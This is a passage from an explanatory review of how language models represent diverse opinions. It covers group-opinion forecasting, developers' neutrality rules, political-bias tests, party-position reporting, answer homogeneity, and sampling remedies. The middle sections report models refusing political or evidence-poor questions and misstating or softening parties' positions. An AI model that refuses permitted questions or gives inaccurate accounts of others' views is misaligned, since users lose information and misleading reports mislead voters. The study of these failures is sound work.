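The researchers tested BGPO on safety ratings of chatbot conversations, emotional reactions to paintings, ratings of photographs, and two collections of survey questions. They measured error with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when a forecast matches people's answers exactly. The table gives the average error within groups for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model.

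| Data | Groups | Best other method | BGPO | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American surveys (OpinionQA) | Political party | 0.043 | 0.024 | 44% |
| International surveys | Country | 0.058 | 0.045 | 22% |
| Safety of conversations | Race | 0.056 | 0.040 | 28% |
| Emotions about paintings | Language | 0.316 | 0.302 | 4% |
| Quality of photographs | Experience in photography | 0.220 | 0.203 | 7% |

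Training the model with a method that rewarded only exact matches made its survey forecasts worse, as one would expect from the 60% and 52% example.

BGPO clearly improved the forecasts, but separating beliefs may not be the only reason. Its error was also lower for the American population as a whole (0.020, compared with 0.035 for the best other method), although that forecast doesn't require separating beliefs. BGPO also generated up to about 13,600 tokens per question in each training step, compared with about 4,100 for the other methods, so some of the gain may come from extra computation.

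Several lists of beliefs can produce the same forecast, so better forecasts don't prove that people hold the listed beliefs. For a painting of a ruined city, the model estimated that 37% of people held a belief that leads to sadness, but no annotator had chosen sadness. It also predicted that 41% of Arabic-language annotators would choose awe, when 80% did.

Li and colleagues tested the beliefs directly with artificial raters that chose objects in a picture by known rules, such as always picking the red one. BGPO sorted the raters' choices by rule almost perfectly. For the rarest rule, which 10% of raters followed, its error was 0.018, compared with 0.361 or more for the label-based methods. In a separate test, assigning credit by raters' group labels alone more than doubled the average error within groups.

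These artificial raters are never undecided, so the test shows that BGPO can find groups that disagree, but not that it can recognise undecided people. Each person in the training data gives only one answer to a question, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that such data can't single out one list of beliefs. In a city where tenants and owners split equally, one belief held by undecided people would fit the answers as well as two opposing beliefs held with certainty. The penalty for longer lists would then favour the single belief, even if the two groups firmly disagreed.

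The method also needs a fixed set of options, so it can forecast who will say yes to a rent cap but can't yet forecast open-ended replies.

### What developers ask of a single reply

A user usually reads one reply, so developers must decide which kind of pluralism it should follow. OpenAI's published rules, the *Model Spec* (2025), rank instructions by authority. Some rules are fixed, while others are defaults that developers or users can change. OpenAI explains the need for defaults with the example of political discussion, where a model has to reconcile neutrality with helping a user explore ideas.

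According to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the 2025 rules included taking an objective point of view by default and being willing to present perspectives from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. The first rule resembles Overton pluralism, and the second resembles steerable pluralism.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises the rules around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. The value most relevant to politics is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

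The model should still be objective by default. According to the Chinese-language news report *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (林, 2026), users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model should not adopt one based on a guess about what the user would like. A user who mentions being a landlord should therefore still get a balanced answer about rent caps, unless they ask for the landlord's side. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version of the spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

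*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses in training, describes the values and behaviour the company wants from Claude. On political questions, it says Claude should give balanced information, prefer neutral words to loaded ones, and generally not volunteer its own opinions. Claude should also be able to make a strong case for most positions when asked. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's reliance on rules, but the two companies want much the same behaviour on contested questions.

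Neither company asks for distributional pluralism here. A model that followed these rules perfectly would give nearly the same balanced answer whenever a user asked about rent caps, and the lack of variety would be deliberate.

### How the companies test their models

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions. It covers 100 topics, each with five versions that run from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A version of GPT-5 graded every reply from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, by looking for five faults:

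- dismissing the user's political view
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side when several legitimate views exist and the user didn't ask for one side
- refusing to discuss a political question without a valid reason

Two older models, o3 and GPT-4o, had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 reduced bias by about 30%. Replies to neutral or mildly slanted questions showed little bias, while charged questions produced more, especially charged liberal ones. Applying the method to real use, OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies showed signs of political bias. That figure covers replies on every subject, including recipes and code, so it doesn't measure how often replies about politics are biased.

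Anthropic published its own test in November 2025, in *Measuring political bias in Claude*. The test used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair contained requests for the same kind of help from opposite political positions, such as an argument for each party's health policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies. A model counted as even-handed if it answered both requests with similar depth and quality. Anthropic also measured how often replies acknowledged opposing arguments and how often models refused.

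| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 3% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 refused 5%, and Llama 4 refused 9%. The gaps among the top four models are too small to support a ranking, particularly when a model from one of the competing companies did the grading. OpenAI's test has a similar weakness because GPT-5 graded GPT-5's answers.

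The tests could also give different results for the same model. A model might answer an angry tenant with an angry attack on landlords, and an angry landlord with an equally angry attack on tenants. It could do well on Anthropic's measure of even-handedness because it treats the two alike, but OpenAI's test would penalise both replies for amplifying the user's language. Anthropic's main measure is closer to a test of fair steerability, while OpenAI's is closer to a test of whether each reply is balanced by itself.

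### Who decides what is contested?

Both tests rely on a prior judgement about which views deserve consideration. OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", so a grader has to know which viewpoints are legitimate. The article *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* complains that the company never defines bias and mostly tries to stop certain behaviours. OpenAI does define bias operationally, through the five faults, but a grader can't tell from them which disputes are open.

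OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it does not want to settle moral questions broadly. It also asked about 1,000 people to judge model replies, and they agreed with a grader based on its Model Spec about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The Center for Human-Compatible AI proposes asking people on each side of a dispute whether a reply fairly represents their view, then choosing the reply whose lowest approval rate from any side is highest. For example, if 90% of supporters and 40% of opponents of a rent cap approve of one reply, while 70% and 65% approve of another, the second would be chosen because its lowest approval rate is 65% rather than 40%.

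This is a good way to check how a reply describes each side's view, since people are well placed to judge summaries of their own position. It is a poor check on facts, because both sides might approve of a reply that gives the wrong figure for last year's rents. Someone must also choose which sides to include, and a city may contain tenants, small landlords, large developers and people who can't find anywhere to rent. The Center accepts that the process won't always produce an ideal answer and recommends it as a default when there is no more specific knowledge.

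### False balance and refusal

A rule in favour of balance could also make models treat well-established facts as matters of opinion. A commenter on *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a discussion of the 2024 version, raised this objection and urged OpenAI to distinguish facts from values. Anthropic's constitution addresses it by limiting reticence mainly to questions where informed people disagree because of their values or because the evidence is unclear, and Claude should say so when the evidence is clear.

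That rule is sensible but hard to apply, because a model has to judge the strength of the evidence before it knows whether balance is appropriate, and it can judge wrongly. For example, whether a rent cap reduces building is a factual question, but a partisan may find the evidence clear while an economist finds it mixed.

Critics also argue that staying out of a dispute is itself a position. The A.V. Club's *OpenAI may now choose to remain neutral* argued that the February 2025 version of the rules was a political stance because it rolled back humanistic protections. OpenAI accepts a version of this argument. According to McKay's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, the company treated refusing to discuss a topic as a kind of agenda in that revision, and so its bias test counts unjustified refusals as a fault.

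A model can explain rent caps without taking a side. The user then gets the facts that a refusal would have withheld, and misses only the verdict, which nobody could check. Another reason to withhold the verdict is that millions of people may ask the same model, and earlier experiments suggest that models can shift users' political opinions even when they are only supposed to inform. Still, critics are right that a developer can't avoid politics this way, because presenting an issue as open favours those who want it to be open.

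### Confident answers from poor evidence

A model that never gives its own opinion can still mislead voters about other people's opinions. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, tested how well models report the positions of political parties. This is a version of "What do people think?", so the answers can be wrong. They cite earlier evaluations in which AI voting tools deviated from parties' official positions 25 to 54% of the time.

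They took policy statements and parties' explanations of their positions from two official voting guides, for the 2025 national elections in Germany and the Netherlands. Each model received a question about one party's position and a passage of evidence, then answered in its own words. The researchers changed the evidence in five ways:

- **Absent**: they removed the relevant passage.
- **Vague**: they rewrote it so that the party's position was unclear.
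- **Contradictory**: they added a passage with an opposing party's position, as if the same party held both.
- **Noisy**: they hid the passage among four irrelevant ones.
- **Counterfactual**: they replaced it with a position far from the party's real one.

Three smaller models graded the replies by majority vote on whether each one represented the evidence accurately, avoided taking sides, and expressed a suitable degree of certainty. The researchers call the last criterion calibration, although it concerns the wording of a reply rather than how often a score is right.

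For Germany, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 91.8% overall, GPT-5.4 scored 91.3% and Qwen3.6 Flash scored 86.6%. The models did best at avoiding partisanship, averaging 98%, and worst at expressing suitable certainty, averaging 85%. With clear evidence, the models averaged 97%, and neither irrelevant passages nor a false position lowered this by more than a point. The average fell to 86% when the evidence was absent, 85% when it was vague and 80% when it was contradictory.

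When the evidence was vague, only 61% of replies passed the check for admitting its limits. Models often attributed a definite position to a passage that didn't contain one. When German passages contradicted each other, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6 Flash frequently chose the first passage and ignored the conflict. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned both positions but didn't fully describe either. The preference for the first passage did not appear in the Dutch data.

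The scores for absent evidence are harder to interpret. GPT-5.4 always declined to answer and got a perfect score. The other two models usually noted that the evidence was missing, but often answered from memory anyway. When they did, Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the party's real position 93% of the time and Qwen3.6 Flash 79%. Peters and colleagues count these answers as faults because they go beyond the evidence provided. They also warn that parties can change their positions after a model's training ends. But the prompt didn't tell the models to use only that evidence, and many voters would prefer an answer that is right 93% of the time, with a warning, to no answer.

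The models also softened the language of political parties, which can make a report of someone's view inaccurate even when it states the position correctly. GPT-5.4 did this most in German, and the effect was strongest for the far-right AfD. Replacing the party's name with a label such as "Party A" reduced the softening, so the models were probably reacting partly to the name. The graders disagreed with each other more about softened language than about other signs of partisanship, and no human graders checked their verdicts. Comparisons between parties are therefore more trustworthy than the scores themselves.

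Peters and colleagues collected only one reply per question, at temperature zero, but sampling more replies might not have revealed the problem with contradictory evidence. A model that always follows the first passage gives the same answer every time, so its low semantic entropy would wrongly suggest confidence. Swapping the order of the passages would be a better test. If the party's reported position changes with the order, the model has not resolved the contradiction.

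## Do models give varied answers? The Infinity-Chat study and its critics

The studies that found ChatGPT's 25 most frequent jokes and the similar plots of model-written stories each tested one kind of writing. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) looked for the same homogeneity across the open-ended requests people send to chatbots. They found that models repeat themselves and give answers similar to those of other models, and they warned that people who keep reading similar text may come to think more alike. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found the evidence weaker than it looks, although part of the effect remained.

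### Fifty answers to the same request

To build Infinity-Chat, Jiang and colleagues drew 26,070 open-ended queries from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They sorted the queries into six broad categories, such as brainstorming, and 17 narrower ones. One user wanted a blurb for a religion called The Next Exodus Society, and another asked what would happen if the air contained twice as much oxygen. Infinity-Chat also includes human ratings of some answers.

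To measure repetition, the researchers had every model answer 100 of the queries 50 times each. For each model and query, they measured the embedding similarity of all 1,225 pairs of answers, on a scale where unrelated texts score close to 0 and identical ones score 1. The average similarity exceeded 0.8 for 79% of the model-query combinations.

Answers from different models were almost as similar. Their average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair, and two models occasionally gave the same answer, character for character.

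In another test, for each query, the researchers pooled 1,250 answers from 25 models and picked out the 50 most alike. If every model had its own distinctive answers, all 50 would come from one model, but on average they came from about eight. Schaeffer and colleagues add that if the models were interchangeable, the 50 would come from about 22. Eight is closer to the figure for distinctive models. No one knows what the number would be for 25 human writers.

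### What models compare time to

The study's best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted the embeddings of 1,250 answers from 25 models in two dimensions and saw one cluster around "time is a river" and another around "time is a weaver".

Schaeffer and colleagues gave 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, almost the same request and collected 750 answers. Two dimensions captured only 25 to 41% of the variation in the answers' embeddings, so a two-dimensional chart could hide much of it. The researchers therefore had another model, Claude Fable 5, record what each answer compared time to. Some answers contained several comparisons, so the shares of answers using each one add up to more than 100%.

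| Time is compared to | Answers | Share of 750 |
|---|---|---|
| A river | 604 | 80.5% |
| A sculptor | 138 | 18.4% |
| A pickpocket | 123 | 16.4% |
| A weaver | 102 | 13.6% |
| Fire | 45 | 6.0% |
| Currency | 31 | 4.1% |
| A train | 31 | 4.1% |
| 30 other things | | under 3% each |

Jiang and colleagues also shared 2,150 answers from 43 of their own models. The river appeared in 90.2% of these, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in 3.3%. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the answers form one dominant group with a long tail of rarer ideas, rather than two clusters.

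Schaeffer and colleagues' description is more accurate, but it doesn't make the models look more varied. Much of the tail comes from 132 answers that offered a choice of several metaphors, mostly from five of the models. Of the 617 answers that gave a single metaphor, 85.1% used the river. They also calculate an effective number of comparisons, which is e raised to the power of the entropy and equals 3 if three comparisons are equally common. For these 617 answers it is 1.86, slightly below the 2 that two equal clusters would give.

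Time was also a favourable example for the original claim. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 11 other topics, including love, silence and food, and each model's answers about time were, on average, more alike than its answers about any of the others.

The two papers now disagree less than the critics' quotations suggest. In September 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues quoted an earlier version of Jiang and colleagues' paper, in which "the responses form just two primary clusters". In the version dated 6 October 2026, Jiang and colleagues call the weaver cluster secondary and caution that their comparison with other answers is not a matched baseline. The count of 3.3% suggests that even "secondary" overstates the weaver cluster's prominence, although that count comes from a set of 43 models that differs from the 25 on the chart.

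### Why a similarity score needs a comparison

A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared their results with pairs of answers to different queries. These pairs had a median similarity of about 0.11, and only about one in 2,000 exceeded 0.8.

This standard is easy to beat because a blurb for a new religion and an explanation of oxygen levels share no subject, vocabulary or format. Any two sensible answers to the same query would be much more similar, whether models or people wrote them.

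Schaeffer and colleagues propose a harder comparison, using pairs of answers to the same query that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. To find these pairs, they had Claude Fable 5 label the main idea of each answer for 15 queries. For 50 queries, they used an algorithm to cluster the answers' embeddings, then paired answers from different clusters.

| Pairs of answers to the same query | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
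|---|---|---|
| Different ideas, according to the labels | 54% | 20% |
| Different clusters of embeddings | 61% | 32% |
| All pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests | 81% | 61% |

The last row comes from a test that used min-p sampling, which excludes any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. Ordinary sampling gave figures at least as high.

A similarity above 0.8 therefore doesn't show that two answers make the same point. But pairs in the original study passed that threshold two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. If every pair with the same idea scored above 0.8, and 20% of the other pairs did too, roughly half of all pairs would need to share an idea to produce the 61%. If 32% of the other pairs scored above 0.8, the share would be about 43%. Both estimates would be higher if some pairs with the same idea scored below 0.8.

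The comparison based on labels is more trustworthy, because the clusters come from the same embeddings whose meaning is in dispute. Both comparisons use text written by models. If models share a style that makes even their different ideas look alike, that style raises the 20% and 32% figures and makes the remaining effect look smaller than it is.

Neither paper measures how varied people's answers to these queries would be. The river has been a metaphor for time since at least Heraclitus, so people might choose it very often too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out by paying crowdworkers to answer three of the prompts, but they suspected that a language model had written most of the submissions and discarded them. Thennal D K and Hatzel did compare models' stories with human texts, and the models varied less. One could reasonably expect something similar for many other creative requests,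 but the Infinity-Chat results can't establish it.

The problem, whatever its size, persists in newer models. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated the original similarity score for their 15 models and found an average of 0.805.

### Why post-training narrows the answers

Jiang and colleagues leave the cause of the repetition open. Other researchers mostly suspect post-training. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured the variety of poems by one 70-billion-parameter model at successive stages of training, scoring it as 100% minus the average similarity between answers. The score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after training on example replies, and to 10.8% after direct preference optimization.

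Zhang and colleagues attribute much of this to the people who rate replies. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to read, so raters may favour the more typical of two equally good replies. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias and describe the rating as

reward = true quality + α × log p(reply under the base model).

The base model's probability stands in for how typical a reply is. If α is above zero, typical replies get extra credit. To estimate α, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of replies with equal correctness scores from HelpSteer, a collection of human ratings, and checked whether the more typical reply in each pair scored higher for helpfulness. It tended to, with α at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the base model.

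Even a small bias can have a large effect when many answers are equally good. Preference training usually maximises the reward while penalising the model for moving away from its earlier probabilities. If β is the strength of that penalty, the best policy among equally good replies is

new probability ∝ (old probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β.

Suppose a base model knows three jokes that people find equally funny, and tells them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If γ is 3, the shares become 78%, 17% and 5%, so the model tells the most common joke far more often even though people don't find it funnier than the others.

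The evidence for the bias is good, but α may partly reflect real differences in quality, because one of two equally correct replies can be clearer, and clear writing may also be more typical. The estimate also uses the average probability per token instead of the probability of the whole reply, so it can't be put directly into the formula to predict γ.

Raters' preferences also cannot explain the whole decline. The base model lost more than half of its variety during training on example replies, before preference training began. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, cite earlier work in which the largest loss came at different stages for different model families. In another study they cite, preference training reduced variety in summaries but made no meaningful difference when models followed general instructions.

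The chat format may contribute too. Developers train chat models with hidden markers that separate the user's message from the reply. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues found that these markers narrow a model's answers to open-ended requests, and that the answers stay similar even at high temperatures.

### Why raising the temperature is not enough

A higher temperature seems the obvious remedy. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, explain why it often disappoints. They begin with two quantities:

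- **Validity**: the total probability that the model gives to valid answers.
- **Diversity**: e^H divided by the number of valid answers, where H is the entropy over the valid answers alone, using natural logarithms.

Suppose a user asks for a random US state and the model answers California half the time and Texas the other half. Its validity is 1, but its diversity is e^H/50 = 2/50 = 0.04. Similarly, when Banayeeanzade and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 for a random city anywhere in the world, it repeatedly named Valparaíso in Chile.

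They trace the problem to two kinds of "miscalibration". This is yet another use of the word, and it refers to how a model ranks and weights possible next tokens, not how often its answers are right.

In the first kind, the model ranks some bad tokens above good ones. To test for this, the researchers had a model continue a text from each of many possible next tokens, using its most likely words from there on, and used a model to judge whether the result made sense. Good and bad tokens were mixed far down the ranking. A rule that keeps only the top-ranked tokens must therefore discard good options or let in bad ones. Larger models were only slightly better.

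In the second kind, a few good tokens have nearly all the probability, and the other good tokens share the remainder with a very large number of bad ones. Suppose one good token has a probability of 0.90, nine others have 0.01 each, and 10,000 bad tokens share the remaining 0.01. A temperature of 2 replaces each probability with its square root, then rescales the results to add up to 1. The bad tokens now have 84% of the total probability, although each one is still very unlikely, and the nine other good tokens have less than 8%.

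These losses compound over a text. In a simplified case where all the good tokens rank first but their probabilities fall off steeply, Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove that a model that almost never makes a mistake loses at least about half its possible diversity at each point where it has a choice. After three such points, it has at most about one-eighth of the possible diversity left.

A model can fail to give varied answers even when it has learned the alternatives. For the US states, the researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B a sampling rule that used the number of valid tokens at each step, but not which tokens were valid. Keeping that many top-ranked tokens was enough for full validity and full diversity at a suitable temperature. The model had ranked all the valid tokens first, but the usual sampling rules couldn't determine how many to keep.

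The definition of diversity treats every valid answer as equally desirable. That is right when the task is to pick a random state or number, but an author continuing the lighthouse story has no reason to want every coherent plot equally often.

These results also bear on a dispute about how to make models' answers more varied. Jiang and colleagues found that the min-p sampling rule left most answers similar, and in text quoted by their critics, they conclude that "more generalizable solutions are needed at the model training level". Schaeffer and colleagues object that one sampling rule's failure doesn't rule out simpler remedies, such as a different prompt. They also cite a reanalysis of human ratings collected by min-p's developers, which found that min-p had no advantage in variety over ordinary sampling. Banayeeanzade and colleagues' work supports part of this objection, because min-p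 is one of the ranking rules they expect to fail.

### Asking for several answers at once

In verbalized sampling, the user or developer prompts the model for several answers with a probability for each, for example five stories about a bear instead of one, and then draws one at random. The draw can be weighted by the stated probabilities or give every answer an equal chance. The user or developer can also request unusual answers by requiring every probability to be below a threshold such as 0.10.

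Zhang and colleagues reason that a model with narrowed output still gives the most typical reply to each prompt. For "Tell me a joke about coffee", that reply is a single well-known joke. If the prompt instead asks for five jokes and their probabilities, the most typical reply is a varied set, which should be closer to what the base model would have produced.

In their tests on poems, stories and jokes, the method produced answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as those produced by asking for one at a time. For the 70-billion-parameter model, it kept about two-thirds of the base model's variety after preference training, while ordinary prompts kept less than a quarter.

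Human raters also noticed the difference. They scored pairs of texts from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| | One at a time | A plain list | A list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, a plain list without probabilities produced almost all of the improvement. Adding probabilities seems to have mattered more for poems and stories, although the raters saw only ten topics for each kind of writing.

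Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, found less benefit in asking for probabilities. They added up the quality scores of all the distinct answers a model gave and divided the total by the highest possible score for that number of answers. With 100 answers to each open-ended request, GPT-4o scored 16.5% when asked to list every answer it could and 13.1% when asked to add probabilities. Llama-3.1-8B scored 16.2% and 14.5%. The two methods were almost equal for both models when the researchers moved the instructions to the system prompt, where Zhang and colleagues had put them.

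The two sets of results are compatible because Zhang and colleagues' raters judged how different two texts were, while Liu and colleagues counted distinct answers and weighted them by quality. A developer who wants many usable ideas may do just as well by asking for a plain list, but asking for probabilities too may still help someone who wants stories that differ more from each other.

Asking a model for a list gives more varied answers but lowers their quality. Liu and colleagues collected 50 answers per request from each of 18 models. Asking for one answer at a time gave 13.7 distinct answers on average, and asking for a list gave 27.8, but the average quality score fell from 4.9 to 3.7. Answers later in a list tended to be worse. On another set of requests, the answers in lists were also about two-thirds shorter. Someone who needs only one good story may therefore be better off not asking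 for a list.

Liu and colleagues also found that the model with the best set of answers changed from request to request. They trained a small program to choose a model for each request, which raised the coverage score from 23.8% for the best single model to 26.3%. Choosing the best model every time would have scored 33.0%.

Rewording a request can also help, although it is less clear how much. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five alternative wordings for prompts such as "Write a metaphor about time", including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling images. All five spread the embeddings further apart. With the strongest prompts, the most common idea's share of classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance, and the share of answers that Claude Fable 5 couldn't classify roughly doubled.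 Some of the extra variety may therefore have been unusual wording or metaphors that were hard to understand.

### Training on people's answers

Developers can also train a model on answers that are as varied as they want its output to be. Skobelev and colleagues tested this with collision probability, which is the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are the same:

C = Σ pᵢ².

They divide the model's figure by the figure for people. Suppose half of people's answers compare time to a river and half to a thief, so C is 0.5. If 80% of the model's answers use the river and 20% use the thief, its C is 0.68 and the ratio is 1.36. The model is too repetitive if the ratio is above 1 and too varied if it is below 1.

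The researchers took four small post-trained models and trained them further on people's answers to three large social surveys. Three of the four started with typical ratios of 1.6 to 2.9, and all four came close to 1 with enough survey data. The researchers then repeated the experiment with human solutions to programming problems, measuring how similar two programs were instead of looking for exact matches. Some models started with too much variety and others with too little, with ratios from 0.74 to 1.64, and training moved the ratios towards 1.

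There is a mathematical reason to expect this. Skobelev and colleagues prove that

|C(people) − C(model)| ≤ √KL(people ‖ model),

where KL is the divergence that Tomov and colleagues used for factual questions. Training on people's answers reduces the divergence. Once it is down to 0.01, for example, the two collision probabilities can't differ by more than 0.1.

A ratio of 1 means that a model's answers are as varied as people's, but the model may still favor different answers. If people chose the river 80% of the time and the thief 20%, a model that chose the river 20% of the time and the thief 80% would also have a ratio of exactly 1.

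The experiments show that language models can avoid repetition, but they are less informative about how to fix a general chatbot. The models had between 2 and 4 billion parameters, and each learned from plenty of human answers to the kind of task it was tested on. Few such collections of human answers exist for stories or advice, and Schaeffer and colleagues' abandoned pilot suggests that new ones may be full of machine-written text. Matching people's variety is also the wrong aim for some requests, such as a single user's question about rent caps.

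### What agreement is worth

Of the answers that settled on one metaphor for time, 85% used the river, and they came from 15 models made by three companies. A confidence score based on agreement would be 0.85. That score is weak evidence that the river is the right or best metaphor, though it might seem to rest on 15 independent judgments.

Agreement between models supports an answer only if they would be less likely to agree on it if it were wrong. This is often true of facts, because a model that is guessing tends to vary its answers. But suppose two models each independently choose the river 80% of the time, whether or not it suits the user's poem. Both will choose it 64% of the time in either case, so their agreement is no evidence that it suits the poem.

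Models trained on similar text and preferences can easily share this tendency. In the example of the three equally funny jokes, preference training raised the most common joke's share from 50% to 78%. A score based on agreement would rise by the same amount, even though the joke was no better.

Changing the prompt can also lower agreement without making the answers worse. Zhang and colleagues tested verbalized sampling on 40 factual questions with at least 20 right answers each, such as naming a US state. The models gave a wider range of right answers than with ordinary prompts, and nearly all their answers were still correct. A developer who measured confidence by agreement would have concluded that the models had become less reliable.

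The probabilities a model writes next to its answers aren't a substitute. When Claude 4 Sonnet listed the states with probabilities, its figures closely followed how often each state's name appears in a large collection of training text. A state that writers mention often is a likely answer, but no more correct than any other.

Agreement among answers to an open-ended request is somewhat useful as a check for nonsense. If most of 50 answers compare time to a river, the model isn't producing words at random, and the familiar metaphor will probably make sense to readers. But someone has to read both metaphors to judge whether comparing time to a thief would suit the poem better.

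## Grading answers when readers disagree

There is no answer key for whether a river or a thief is the better metaphor in a poem about time, so grades have to come from people or from a model that imitates their judgments.

Older automatic methods compare an answer with one reference text. BLEU counts the short runs of words that two texts share, and BERTScore compares embeddings of their words. These methods work fairly well for translation, where good answers are similar. But if the reference continuation of the lighthouse story describes a storm, a clumsy story about a storm can score higher than a good one about a letter. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) reports that model judges usually do better than these measures, although their agreement with people is only low to moderate.

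### Ratings, choices and rubrics

The simplest way to collect grades is to ask readers for a number. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people scored each of 300 model answers from 0 to 100, and the researchers used the average as the reference score. Averaging assumes that each answer has one level of quality, that readers measure it with some error, and that a score of 70 means the same to all of them. According to *PEBS* (2026), a paper on differences between raters, some people use only a small part of the scale, some stretch it, and some start from a higher baseline. Suppose one reader gives two lighthouse stories 80 and 70, and another gives them 30 and 60. Each reader prefers a different story, but the second story wins by an average of 65 to 55 because the reader who prefers it used more of the scale.

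Pairwise choices avoid this problem because each reader has one vote. But a vote doesn't show how much better the winner is, or whether either story is any good. Researchers often convert the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, as the organisers of the joke contest did. The model gives each answer one score for all readers and treats their disagreement as chance.

A rubric divides quality into criteria. Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams (2023), in *A Confederacy of Models*, used one to grade stories about a fight between a pterodactyl and Ignatius J. Reilly, the hero of a comic novel. Creative writing students gave each story up to ten points on each of ten criteria, including plot, originality, dark humour, and spelling and layout. GPT-4's stories averaged 80.2 points out of 100, and the human writers' stories averaged 70.1. The human writers did better on originality (8.0 to 7.6)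 and humour (6.4 to 6.0), so a rubric with only those two criteria would have put them ahead. Anyone who uses a rubric therefore assumes that readers agree on which criteria matter and how much.

Readers may also apply the same criteria differently. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three readers graded 30 Korean essays with a shared rubric. They agreed more closely on total scores than on creativity or natural phrasing. All three gave each model's essays a higher average than the students' essays, but they ranked the models differently.

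### Twenty-five readers for each answer

Most collections of ratings have too few readers per answer to show how opinion divides. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgements of answers in Infinity-Chat. They sorted the models' answers to each of 50 requests into 15 clusters and picked one answer from each cluster so that raters would see different ideas. Each of these answers received 25 ratings from 1 to 5, for a total of 18,750. The other 12,500 judgements compared pairs of answers, with ten pairs per request and 25 judgements per pair. Raters could call one answer much better or slightly better, or call the two similar. The 2,296 raters came from the recruitment site Prolific, so they were ordinary readers, not experts.

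The researchers measured disagreement by the entropy of the 25 votes, which can be at most 2.32 bits with five options. Most pairs had an entropy towards the upper end of the range, and for some the votes were spread almost evenly over all five options.

The entropy of readers' grades can exaggerate their disagreement because it ignores the order of the grades. If 13 readers give an answer a 4 and 12 give it a 5, the entropy is about 1 bit. It is the same if 13 readers give it a 1 and 12 give it a 5, although only the second group disagrees about whether the answer is good.

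Other evidence suggests that serious disagreement is common. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) examined a collection in which several people rated the helpfulness of each reply from 0 to 4. The ratings differed by at least two points for 43% of replies, and 24% received both low and high ratings.

### What a single winner leaves out

Suppose 25 readers compare two openings, A and B, for the lighthouse story. A could win by 13 votes to 12 or by 24 to 1. If a developer records only the winner, both results get the same label, "A is better".

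| | 13 to 12 | 24 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded winner | A | A |
| Share of votes for A | 52% | 96% |
| Entropy of the votes | 1.00 bits | 0.24 bits |
| Difference in Bradley–Terry scores | 0.08 | 3.18 |

The last row is the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's votes to B's. The votes support a difference about 40 times as large in the second case.

A reward model trained on the label alone can't learn this. Its training penalty is −log q, where q is the probability it gives to A winning. The penalty keeps falling as q approaches 1, so training pushes the model towards certainty in both cases. Training on all 25 votes as separate examples avoids this problem. As with the logarithmic reward for forecasts about rent caps, the model then does best by predicting A's actual share of the vote, 52% in the close case and 96% in the other.

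The narrow win could also be luck. If 52% of all readers prefer A, a new panel of 25 would choose B about 42% of the time. As with the two cities and their rent caps, even the full vote count doesn't show whether readers have firm, opposing tastes or are each undecided.

### Do model scores fail where readers differ?

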